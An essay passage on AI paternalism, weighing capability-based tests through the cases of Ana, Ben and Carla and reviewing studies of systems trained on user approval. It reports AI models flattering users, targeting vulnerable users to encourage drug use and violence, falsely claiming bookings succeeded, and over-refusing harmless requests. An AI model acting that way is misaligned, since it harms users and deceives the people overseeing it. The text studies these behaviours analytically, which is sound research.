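- The basic-minimum condition: if she had an option above all the thresholds before, she must still have one afterwards. In symbols, Q* must not become empty.
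- The life-plan condition: for every plan b that was in M, she must still have some option b′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b), meaning that b′ is at least as good as b for every one of her goals.

Suppose Carla's assistant persuades the park rangers to keep her off the cliff, so she can no longer climb without a rope. She still has two options above the threshold, so the assistant has met the basic-minimum condition. But it has broken the life-plan condition, because neither remaining option scores a 9 for climbing. It would break that condition wherever we set the safety threshold, and even if we added safety to Carla's goals.

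The assistant could meet the life-plan condition by giving Carla an equally good substitute. Some climbers go without a rope above deep water, where those who fall usually land safely. If Carla would score that at 9 for climbing and 4 for family, she would lose nothing, as measured by v, when the cliff closed.

Both conditions are necessary for an interaction to be acceptable, but they aren't sufficient. Hardly anyone would approve of an assistant getting rid of Carla's rope, yet this would meet both conditions, since she would keep the two plans in M and one of them is above the threshold.

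Keeping the scores separate changes the result. Suppose the assistant decided that family counts five times as much as climbing and added the weighted scores. Giving up climbing would get 1 + 30 = 31, and climbing without a rope would get 9 + 20 = 29. The assistant could then close the cliff and claim that Carla had lost nothing, because her best option was still available. London and Heidari avoid a single scale partly because using one means assuming that a person can trade any part of her life against any other.

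The egg collector, who must climb without a rope or go hungry, has an empty Q* from the start. London and Heidari say that in such cases others must at least avoid worsening his access to the basics. They regard his situation as a moral failing that ought to be put right.

### Dragged off the wrong train

London and Heidari think that overriding a competent adult is occasionally justified. They adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman, in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown, but he is so absorbed in the conversation that when a downtown train arrives, he says goodbye and jumps on. His friend steps in after him and drags him off by the hand. He is upset until she tells him it was the wrong train.

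According to London and Heidari, paternalism like this is justified when four things are true:

- The friend knows what he would choose if he were well informed and acting on his considered values.
- He is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
- She can't tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
- The burden she imposes on him does not outweigh the risk he would otherwise face.

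London and Heidari took the first three requirements from Goldman and added proportion. The friend would have violated that requirement if she had stopped the whole train or injured him.

This resembles Mill's unsafe bridge, but London and Heidari also use it to argue that the values that count are those of the person being helped. The friend acted rightly because of where he wanted to go, regardless of her own opinion of uptown. They find the same idea in the legal standard of substituted judgement, which they trace to English law of 1860. Under that standard, someone deciding for a patient who can't decide for herself should try to choose what she would have chosen, given her goals and values.

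Critics of substituted judgement object that it can be hard to know what someone else would want, and an assistant would face the same difficulty. London and Heidari warn that people who override others are likely to be too sure that they understand those others' values, and that such mistakes will probably be common. They say explicitly that they are not recommending paternalistic AI systems. Substituted judgement is also meant for people who can't decide for themselves, and an assistant can normally just ask a competent adult what they want.

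If any of the four requirements is missing, the paternalism is unjustified. For example, a daughter might buy a device that monitors her elderly father and reports to her, because she cares more about his safety than his privacy. If he cares more about his privacy, the device is being used to promote her view of what is good for him rather than his own.

An assistant can't drag anyone off a train, but it could falsely tell Ana that the supplement was out of stock, or threaten to stop managing Carla's calendar if she went to the cliff. London and Heidari would call the first deception and the second coercion. They consider each both wrong in itself and a common means of paternalism.

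### Applying the test to Ana, Ben and Carla

Ana's case may qualify, but only when the assistant can't warn her in time, as with the repeat order due to go out at midnight. Holding that order until morning would meet all four requirements. Blocking the supplement at every pharmacy in town would be disproportionate even if the assistant couldn't warn her in time.

Ben's case depends on whether weakness of will can count as ignorance. He knows the odds and what he owes, and he remembers why he set the cap. On an ordinary reading, he isn't ignorant of any relevant fact, so the assistant may not override him.

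A defender of the override could cite Aristotle, who compared weak-willed people to drunks who have knowledge but aren't using it. Perhaps Ben knows about the rent but isn't really thinking about it. But then the assistant can remind him. If he still wants to gamble and the assistant still calls him ignorant, it is treating his disagreement with last month's decision as proof that he has forgotten something.

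London and Heidari's own examples include people much like Ben. Someone who expects to get drunk might install software beforehand that stops him from sending texts he would regret. Existing versions give him maths problems to test whether he is sober. An older person might set up a system that blocks the purchase of gift cards after a suspicious message. London and Heidari classify such systems as justified paternalism, but the drunk need not be ignorant of anything, since he may know exactly whom he is texting and what the text says.

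These systems are permissible, in their view, because the person starts them himself, to prevent specific behaviour he can foresee, and because the restrictions are limited in length and extent. This is a better argument for Ben's cap than ignorance is. He asked for the cap, he foresaw evenings like this one, and it affects only his gambling. But the cap has no end date, so the argument supports keeping it tonight more strongly than keeping it permanently. It is also hard to design a test for Ben's state, since a gambler caught up in a losing streak may still be excellent at maths.

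Whether the cap breaks the life-plan condition depends on what Ben values. Suppose his goals are paying his debts and seeing his friends. An evening's gambling scores 2 and 3 for these, and playing football scores 6 and 7. Football scores higher on both goals, so gambling isn't in M, and blocking it doesn't break the condition. But suppose Ben also values excitement, for which gambling scores 8 and football 4. Football no longer scores higher on every goal. If no other option does either, gambling is in M, and with no substitute as good, keeping the cap breaks the condition.

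The assistant would therefore have to know whether Ben values excitement on reflection or only craves it tonight. The model doesn't cover the case where he says he has reconsidered and his values have changed, because London and Heidari treat a person's values, v, as fixed and leave changes in them for later work.

Carla does not qualify, because she already has the facts. If the assistant learns something new about the cliff, such as a recent rockfall, it has plenty of time to tell her.

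### Could society ban the climb anyway?

London and Heidari also say that some activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, are so dangerous that society can reasonably take steps to prohibit them. They add that a ban for the climbers' own good has to meet their criteria for justified paternalism. It is hard to see how a ban could meet them in Carla's case. She isn't ignorant, and anyone who wants to warn her can. The ban would also remove a plan from M without replacing it, which violates the life-plan condition.

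A defender might argue that laws have to apply to everyone, and that the authorities can't interview each person who climbs without ropes, many of whom may be badly informed. This might justify a law, but the four requirements concern a particular person, and Carla's assistant deals with only one climber, so it can ask her what she knows.

The ban might instead protect rescuers or people standing below. London and Heidari say that people are free to pursue any reasonable life plan that doesn't interfere with the basic entitlements of others. Protecting others would be a more convincing reason for a ban, although their life-plan condition, as written, contains no exception for it.

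Someone could also deny that climbing without a rope is a "reasonable" plan. But then Carla's considered values would no longer determine which plans she is free to pursue. London and Heidari would need a standard for judging her ends, and their model has none beyond the basic thresholds, which they say people may choose to fall below.

### Why a record of choices is not enough

An assistant can't apply these tests without knowing v, and it can't tell from a record of someone's choices which ones followed v and which followed a passing preference. London and Heidari think people's everyday preferences are largely consistent with v, but overriding someone is justified only in the exceptional cases where they aren't. For example, an observer who knew only that the man had boarded the downtown train would conclude that he wanted to go downtown.

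Even if Carla made every choice on reflection, her choices would not reveal v. Suppose that in a year she spends 12 weekends climbing without a rope and 40 with her family. The noisy-choice model would count the climbs as errors because they are rarer. By her considered values, neither choice is an error, because those values rank neither option above the other. A reward function compares every pair of options on one scale, but v can leave a pair unranked. An assistant that used the reward function in place of v might stop her climbing and conclude that it had helped her.

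The record doesn't contain the thresholds either. London and Heidari take theirs from a theory of what people are entitled to, and that theory is not very exact. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, which proposes using capabilities to audit medical AI tools, Ratti and Graves (2025) note that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's threshold lies. If we set Carla's safety threshold at 2, climbing without a rope would be in Q*, but at 8, even climbing with a rope would fall short.

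The assistant could learn much more about v by talking with Carla. But it would then depend on her own account of what she values, which makes it harder to claim that her considered choice goes against her values.

### Do capability theories drift towards paternalism?

London and Heidari's test is strict enough to protect Carla, but some philosophers doubt that a capability theory can keep to such a strict limit. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), Ian Carter distinguishes three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings (what people actually do and are), each with different implications for paternalism. He finds that capability theorists move between these accounts because they have two conflicting aims. They want to leave people free, which favours capabilities, and to avoid making a fetish of opportunities, which favours functionings.

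Carter, quoted in Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017), argues that even the least paternalist of the three accounts needs a list of functionings to identify which capabilities matter. Carter argues that only a fourth account, on which freedom has value regardless of what it is the freedom to do, would remove every trace of paternalism.

Taking away Carla's rope leaves M unchanged and breaks neither of London and Heidari's conditions, but it removes one of her options, so Carter's account can explain why she has lost some freedom. However, Carter's account also assigns value to trivial options. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that lets people play music without reaching for their phones. For many users, this adds an option without advancing anything they care about, and a theory of what AI should do for people has to account for that.

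Begon would solve this differently, by defining capabilities as control over central areas of life rather than as opportunities to function in particular, valuable ways. Carla's capability for bodily health would then include control over what risks she takes with her body, and she would be using that capability when she climbed. Somebody would still have to decide which areas are central, so Carter might see some paternalism here too. But the list would no longer imply that the healthy choice is the valuable one.

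Capability theorists usually reply that they promote capabilities as a rule and make people function in certain ways only as an exception. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, examines Nussbaum's exceptions and derives five kinds that are more or less unavoidable for a capability theory. Begon describes an exception that bears directly on Carla. Nussbaum is reluctant to let adults permanently give up a major capability, so she would prohibit voluntary slavery, drug use and suicide.

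Since death ends every capability, concern for people's future capabilities could justify a great deal of interference. Suppose each ropeless climb carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Carla will almost certainly survive her next climb, but if she makes 20 a year for 30 years, the chance that one of them kills her is about 45 per cent. The further ahead an assistant looks, the stronger its case for stopping her becomes, and the same reasoning applies to motorcycling and heavy drinking.

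London and Heidari's conditions give some protection against this. Whether an interaction meets them depends on the options a person has before she chooses, not on what happens afterwards. When the assistant books Carla's trip, she can still decide to stay at home, so the assistant has not emptied her Q*, even if she later falls. The conditions also restrict what others do to her, not what she does herself. However, London and Heidari model only the time of the interaction and leave open how long a period to consider, which they acknowledge is an ethical question.

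In *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, Brune (2018) argues that capabilities can't be separated from functionings in the way Nussbaum needs. People acquire many capabilities, such as reading, swimming and keeping up friendships, by using them, and adults who stop reading for long enough can lose the ability. A government also can't tell how well someone has developed such a capability without seeing her use it. Brune concludes that anyone who wants to promote people's abilities, and not just their external opportunities, must promote functionings throughout those people's lives.

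An assistant can do so much for a person that he may lose skills. If Ben's assistant handles all his money, he may forget how to budget. An assistant that aims to protect his capabilities might refuse to do his accounts so that he stays in practice. But Ben's need for practice doesn't give anyone the right to make him practise, just as a former French student doesn't have to keep reading French. Planning one's life also takes practice, so an assistant that kept overriding Ben would weaken one of the capabilities it aims to protect.

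In *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Begon (2015) replies to the broader worry by distinguishing a policy's goal from a theory of well-being. She argues that a capability-based policy aims to respect people as autonomous agents rather than to make their lives go as well as possible. On her definition, paternalism also requires that the interfering party distrusts the other person's ability to decide and thinks its own judgement is better. So an assistant need not be acting paternalistically if it keeps Ben's cap because he asked it to, since it is relying on his judgement. It would be acting paternalistically if it kept the cap because it had concluded that he couldn't be trusted with money.

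Begon also thinks that freedom, as a political goal, requires control. She discusses Sen's example of a disabled woman who can go out whenever she wants because volunteers always help her. Sen sees no difference between her capability and that of a woman whose servants have to obey her. Begon sees one, because the volunteers' goodwill might run out, and the woman might have to work to keep it. An assistant that could block Carla's trips but always chose to allow them would be like the volunteers. Carla would get to climb, but only as long as the assistant approved. That is a reason not to give it the power to block her trips, even if it would never use it.

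## What do systems trained on choices and approval do when a choice is harmful?

London and Heidari describe how an assistant ought to treat people, but what existing systems do with a harmful choice depends on their training. Many rely heavily on data about what people click on and approve of. Studies of a social network, simulations and real conversations suggest that training on approval makes a system more likely to go along with a harmful choice, because people often like systems that do. Developers also add written rules that sometimes discourage this.

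### From a click to a training signal

A recommender system ranks items by predicting what a user will do with each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. They say that such a system can be seen as optimising for revealed preferences, because it treats engagement with an item as a sign that the user wants to see it. If Ben stops to watch a video of a stranger winning a jackpot, the system becomes more likely to show him similar videos.

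Chat assistants learn from approval in a similar way. During training, the developer has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Part of the score can come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A thumbs-up is also a choice, but we learn less from it than from a purchase. The user usually hasn't seen alternative answers, gives up nothing by rating, and often rates the answer before acting on it. If Ana gives her assistant a thumbs-up for ordering the supplement quickly, that is evidence that she is pleased with the order, not that the supplement is good for her.

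Developers also pay people to compare answers. A rater who compares two replies to Ana is choosing how an assistant should treat someone else, so the rater's choice reveals an opinion about assistants rather than a preference about her own life, such as which supplement to take.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace the main methods of training on preferences back to revealed preference theory. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79 per cent never defined or described values. The share using preferences is high partly because they found the papers by starting with four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, and collecting later papers that cited them. They also quote the acknowledgement in a paper on training GPT-3, an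 early OpenAI language model, that the preferences were those of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

### What people click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

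Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform when the system ranks their tweets. By the standard of revealed preference, they prefer the ranked feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked them, participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. People expressed more anger in the ranked tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier after reading them, though also slightly happier.

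These results show that two measures of the same people's preferences can disagree, much as Ben's two requests do. They don't show that the ranked feed was bad for anyone. The survey also had people rate every tweet in turn, whereas in ordinary use they would have scrolled past many of them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility between political camps. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the ranked feed. A platform that ranked posts by survey answers instead of clicks might satisfy its users better and still leave them with a worse opinion of their political opponents.

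The audit covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also point to experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram, in which ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. So the feed may provoke anger in the short term without changing attitudes for long.

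### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

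In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. Together, the changes weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A small example shows how adding approval to a score can change a system's behaviour. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to lift the cap, and the developer scores two possible replies out of 10:

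| | Users' approval | Everything else in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the cap and congratulate him | 9 | 3 |
| Remind him why he set it | 4 | 8 |

If approval makes up 30 per cent of the total, the reminder scores 6.8 and the congratulations score 4.8. If it makes up 70 per cent, the congratulations score 7.2 and the reminder scores 5.2. Changing the weights reverses the assistant's behaviour, even though its information about Ben and gambling is the same.

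OpenAI also relied too much on approval when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of users had tried the model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. It had made several changes at once and gave no figures in its account for how much each contributed, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

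### Simulated users with harmful habits

A simulation can isolate the effect of approval more cleanly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. They had other language models play the users and rate its replies, then trained it repeatedly on those ratings.

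In one setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist that he badly wants to do something harmful, such as take a drug, and gives a thumbs-up if the chatbot supports him. Before it was trained on this feedback, the model almost never encouraged such users. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, the users were undecided, and the model learned to leave out the harmful consequences so that more would go ahead.

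Unsurprisingly, a model learns to encourage people if the researchers design the users to reward encouragement. The results are more worrying when only a few users do so. Suppose 98 out of 100 users rate a warning +1 and encouragement −1, and the other two do the opposite. A model that warns everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96. A model that warns the 98 and encourages the two scores 100, so training favours this behaviour if the model can tell the users apart.

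Williams and colleagues found that this happened even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement. The model identified those users from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often failed to detect the change. An assistant with a good record among gamblers could therefore still treat Ben badly if his writing suggests that he likes to be encouraged.

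The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples from ordinary safety training did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In a setting where the assistant couldn't complete a user's booking, the model trained on unfiltered data had learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. The model trained on filtered data instead learned to talk people out of making the trip.

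When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always cited the user's well-being to justify the harmful encouragement. A system's stated concern for a person is therefore poor evidence that it is acting on any standard of what is good for them.

No real people took part in the experiments. The models are now old and were small even in 2024, although Google's somewhat larger Gemma 2 models gave similar results. The experiments show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but they don't measure how often it does so in products people use.

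### People like to hear that they were right

Real people seem to reward flattery, at least in conversations about their quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. Across 11,587 prompts, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. When users described harmful actions, including self-harm and irresponsible behaviour, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of replies that took a side.

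One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts whose writers were voted in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. Readers' votes are an imperfect guide to who was at fault, but they are probably not wrong half the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, but they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and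 colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, reports that participants rated the flattering model's replies 9 per cent higher in quality.

A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the model to flatter. Some of the harm would fall on people who never rate anything, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. An objection on the friend's behalf would be of the third kind, which concerns people other than the user, and the ratings don't reflect it at all.

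The experiments measured people's intentions just after a conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The researchers also had only one side of each story in the live conversations. A person who was right would have had good reason to prefer the model that agreed with her.

### How users rated conversations with Claude

A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their own purposes during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened to the user afterwards.

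Severe cases were rare. The most common, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

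Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, since their conversations often included expressions of regret. A system can therefore learn from approval only about harms that users notice. Ana would give her assistant a thumbs-up for as long as she believed the supplement was safe. Ben might come back in the morning and complain that his assistant had let him gamble, and a system that learned from his complaint would have some evidence about what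 he values. If he never came back, it would learn only that he was pleased at the time.

People may have liked these conversations for reasons unrelated to the danger. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a different answer. They also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. By their definition, Ben isn't disempowered just because he asked an assistant to hold him to his limit.

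Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how people would judge an answer and supplies the score used in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes favoured an answer that was more likely to weaken the user's judgement. The researchers had chosen the prompts to provoke such answers, so the experiment shows that the score has this weakness but not how common it is.

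### What developers add in writing

Sharma and colleagues note that training now often uses artificial examples generated from a written specification or "constitution", as well as people's approval. OpenAI's Model Spec is one such document.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI said that it aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as this is safe and feasible. In the April 2025 version, it described harmful instructions as "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm" and told its models to obey users except in specific categories that call for refusal or extra caution. When OpenAI announced one version, it said that it intended the document to cover every reason it had for wanting a model to refuse. It also said that models should help users "make their own best decisions", which includes working out their goals, clarifying their assumptions and giving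 critical feedback where appropriate.

These principles would often lead an assistant to act differently from one that had learned only from users' ratings:

| | What users' ratings would probably reward | What OpenAI's stated principles suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Placing the order promptly | Telling her about the interaction, then letting her decide |
| Ben | Lifting the cap and saying he deserves some fun | Asking what has changed since he set it |
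| Carla | Booking the trip and praising her courage | Discussing the danger frankly, then booking the trip unless an exception applies |

The principles don't settle Ben's case, because an aim of maximising his autonomy could support either of his two requests.

An assistant that learned from ratings would book Carla's trip because she would be pleased, and one that followed the principles would book it because the decision is hers. The different reasons would matter if she asked whether she was too good a climber to fall. OpenAI's example of an instruction that harms the user herself is a request for self-harm instructions. Carla doesn't want to be hurt, so on an ordinary reading her request isn't like that, although a developer could write a separate exception for dangerous sports.

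A suicidal crisis is different because the person may be unable to decide competently at that moment. Sharma and colleagues used a vulnerability scale that lists acute crisis as an example of severely compromised capacity, and they think immediate safety should take precedence over empowering the user in such cases. A soft paternalist could agree without claiming to know which ends are good for people. This reasoning doesn't apply to Carla, who has been calm for months.

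Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured it. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested also endorsed many actions that a frank adviser would have questioned.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, called over-refusal, by refusing harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, an assistant might refuse to book Carla a hotel because it is near the cliff. The studies of flattery and disempowerment don't measure over-refusal, so a model that disapproved of everything its users did could score very well on Cheng and colleagues' tests. To learn whether a model follows a principle of autonomy, testers would also have to count how often it turns away competent adults who risk only themselves.

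### Where a refusal comes from

If Ben's assistant refuses to lift the cap, it may have learned to do so from users' ratings, paid raters' comparisons, or examples based on a written rule. It may also have learned to refuse from the text it was first trained on, in which people often advise gamblers to stop.

Users' ratings can teach a model to resist some choices. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, most users in the mixed groups rewarded honest discouragement, and the model kept discouraging them. But it had learned which users like to be discouraged rather than which choices are harmful. Two people with the same craving could get opposite answers because one seemed independent and the other easily led. If Ben's assistant had learned to refuse in this way, it would let him gamble whenever it predicted that he would not approve of a refusal.

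Paid raters can teach a model to refuse even when the user will be annoyed. One of the safety datasets that Williams and colleagues added consists of people's comparisons between answers, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. A refusal learned from such data comes from other people's choices about how an assistant should behave, rather than the user's own choices. If the developer asks raters to prefer the safer answer, it has added a standard before the learning begins. If the raters use their own judgement, the model learns what they approve of, and they may be wrong about what is good for Ben.

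When an assistant refuses to do something that a user clearly wants and would have rewarded, the refusal probably doesn't come from that user's approval. The evidence for this is fairly good. In the simulations, training on approval removed the model's resistance with exactly the users who disliked it. OpenAI believes that giving more weight to users' ratings made its model more compliant, and Claude's users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk.

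It is much harder to tell whether a particular refusal comes from a written rule or from raters' opinions. OpenAI says that its training takes into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, as well as whether users like them. People outside the company see only the resulting behaviour, and many different combinations of these criteria could produce the same refusal. Asking the assistant for its reasons wouldn't settle the matter either, because Williams and colleagues' model readily cited users' well-being while encouraging them to harm themselves.

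A developer could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one copy's training includes the written rules, and then giving both copies requests like Ana's, Ben's and Carla's. If only the copy with the rules refused to book Carla's trip, the rules would be responsible. If both refused, the refusal would more likely reflect what raters, or the people who wrote the training text, think about climbing without a rope.

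## Can an AI decline to help without claiming to know what is good for the person?

A shopkeeper can refuse to sell fireworks to a man shouting threats at his neighbour without having an opinion about what is good for the man. People often decline requests because someone else would get hurt, the law forbids it, or it isn't their job. If an AI assistant could have reasons like these, it could refuse some requests without working out the user's true preferences or relying on a theory of what is good for her. Several researchers think such reasons can come from the norms of an assistant's role.

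### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against what they call the preferentist approach to AI. They describe it as a cluster of four views and say that most methods assume at least two of them:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
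- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person does whatever best satisfies her preferences.
- An AI aligned with many people does whatever best satisfies their combined preferences.

To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose Carla values a roped climb at 6 and surviving a ropeless climb at 10, and her chance of dying without the rope is 1 in 1,000. If she counts death as a loss of 1,000, the ropeless climb is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, so she should leave the rope at home. If she counts it as a loss of 10,000, the ropeless climb is worth 9.99 − 10 = −0.01, so she should take the rope.

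Carla can use expected utility theory to work out what follows from each number, but not to decide how bad she should think death is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a theory of instrumental rationality. It requires preferences to be consistent but does not specify where they should come from or which are acceptable. An assistant with only this theory could correct Carla's arithmetic but could not object to the values she started with.

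They also deny that a rational person must rank every pair of options. The usual argument that she must is called a money pump. Suppose Carla can't rank a climbing trip against a family holiday, even if the trip comes with a £50 voucher. She swaps the trip and voucher for the holiday, then swaps the holiday for the trip alone. Neither swap looked like a loss to her, but she no longer has the £50 voucher.

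Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the reply that Carla can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. If the reply works, she can leave the two unranked without being irrational. An assistant that ranked them for her would steer her towards an outcome she had never preferred.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, which come from people's values and reasons, are useful evidence of what people care about but should not be an AI's target. They would instead align each system with norms that suit its social role, so a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road and a general-purpose assistant would live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

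They think developers already do something similar when they train models on people's ratings. Paid raters usually judge which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, and this may not be the answer they personally prefer. The model learns a standard from the raters' judgements, even if its developers say it is learning the raters' preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, but it lets those values change. It also respects other people, so it might refuse a request to harm them directly.

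They give no example of an assistant refusing someone who endangers only herself. An assistant that followed these norms would probably discuss the climb with Carla and then book it. Ben's case would be harder, because he could be giving in to an impulse tonight or changing his values, and the norms call for a different response to each.

### A pharmacist, a bank clerk and a climbing instructor

Human roles offer clearer examples of declining. A pharmacist might refuse to sell anything that interacts with a customer's recorded medicine until she has spoken to the customer. When Ana orders such a product, the pharmacist holds the order and phones her, then lets Ana decide. The pharmacist doesn't need to know whether Ana cares more about her health or her grandmother's advice, because customers rely on the pharmacist to check for interactions.

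Now suppose Ben's bank removes a spending limit one day after the customer asks, and Ben agreed to this rule when he set his limit. A clerk who tells him to wait until tomorrow isn't judging his gambling, because the clerk would tell a customer who wanted to buy a piano the same thing. Ben's assistant could decline on the same ground if it had explained such a rule when he set the cap. But in the original case nobody discussed how the cap would be removed, so the assistant has no agreed rule to apply.

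Carla might also ask an instructor who teaches with ropes to lead her up the cliff without them. He can decline while believing she has every right to go. Perhaps he doesn't want to watch someone die, or he worries that his other clients would lose confidence in him.

An assistant is less like the instructor. Carla wants it to book a train and a hotel, as a travel agent would, and a travel agent who insisted on approving what customers did after they arrived would seem to overstep. The assistant's developer may not want its product to play any part in a death, but that is a weak reason to refuse her a train ticket that the railway would sell to anyone.

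The pharmacist, the clerk and the instructor all decline openly, and none of them stops the person from going elsewhere.

### Terms that people with different values could accept

Every norm will have people who dislike it, so its supporters have to explain why those people should accept it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its norms, and they think developers should be able to justify those norms to everyone "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". For example, they suggest that we might give copyright holders a veto over building a model that could generate copyrighted stories, out of respect for their claim to own the work, even if most users say they would enjoy the model and adding up their answers would favor building it.

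Gabriel begins with people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. He argues that people disagree less about these interests than about which ends are rational, and that an AI aligned with these interests would not help with self-harm. He therefore proposes, as a rough limit on acceptable AI, that it should not act in ways that harm human interests.

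This boundary is clearer for someone in despair who wants to hurt herself than for Carla. The climb endangers her health, but refusing to help limits her autonomy, and Gabriel's list includes both health and autonomy. The boundary also relies on a view of what is good for people, so it gives the assistant a different kind of reason from the bank clerk's.

Gabriel doesn't think interests are enough by themselves, because they don't determine how to weigh one person's claims against another's or whose interests count. He would combine them with the user's own direction under moral principles. He looks for fair ways to choose those principles rather than having developers pick the moral theory they think is true, because the technology would then impose that theory on reasonable people who disagree with it.

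One way to choose principles is to find ones that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. Rights against violence and bodily interference have wide support, but they mainly protect Carla from other people. Another way is to have people vote or deliberate. A third is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would choose safety and suggests, more tentatively, that they would also choose opportunities for human control.

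Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to book a ropeless climb. Ninety-five have thought about it for months, and the other five decided last night after a break-up and would cancel within days. Behind the veil, someone who didn't know which of the 100 she was might accept a rule that the assistant waits three days before making such a booking. The rule would delay the 95 by three days and give the other five time to reconsider.

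The rule does not assume that climbing is a bad goal. But the person behind the veil has to weigh a short delay for many people against a few deaths. If she gave survival enough weight, she might choose a ban, and Carla would then have to accept a refusal because of how someone else weighed the risks.

### Richer descriptions of what people value

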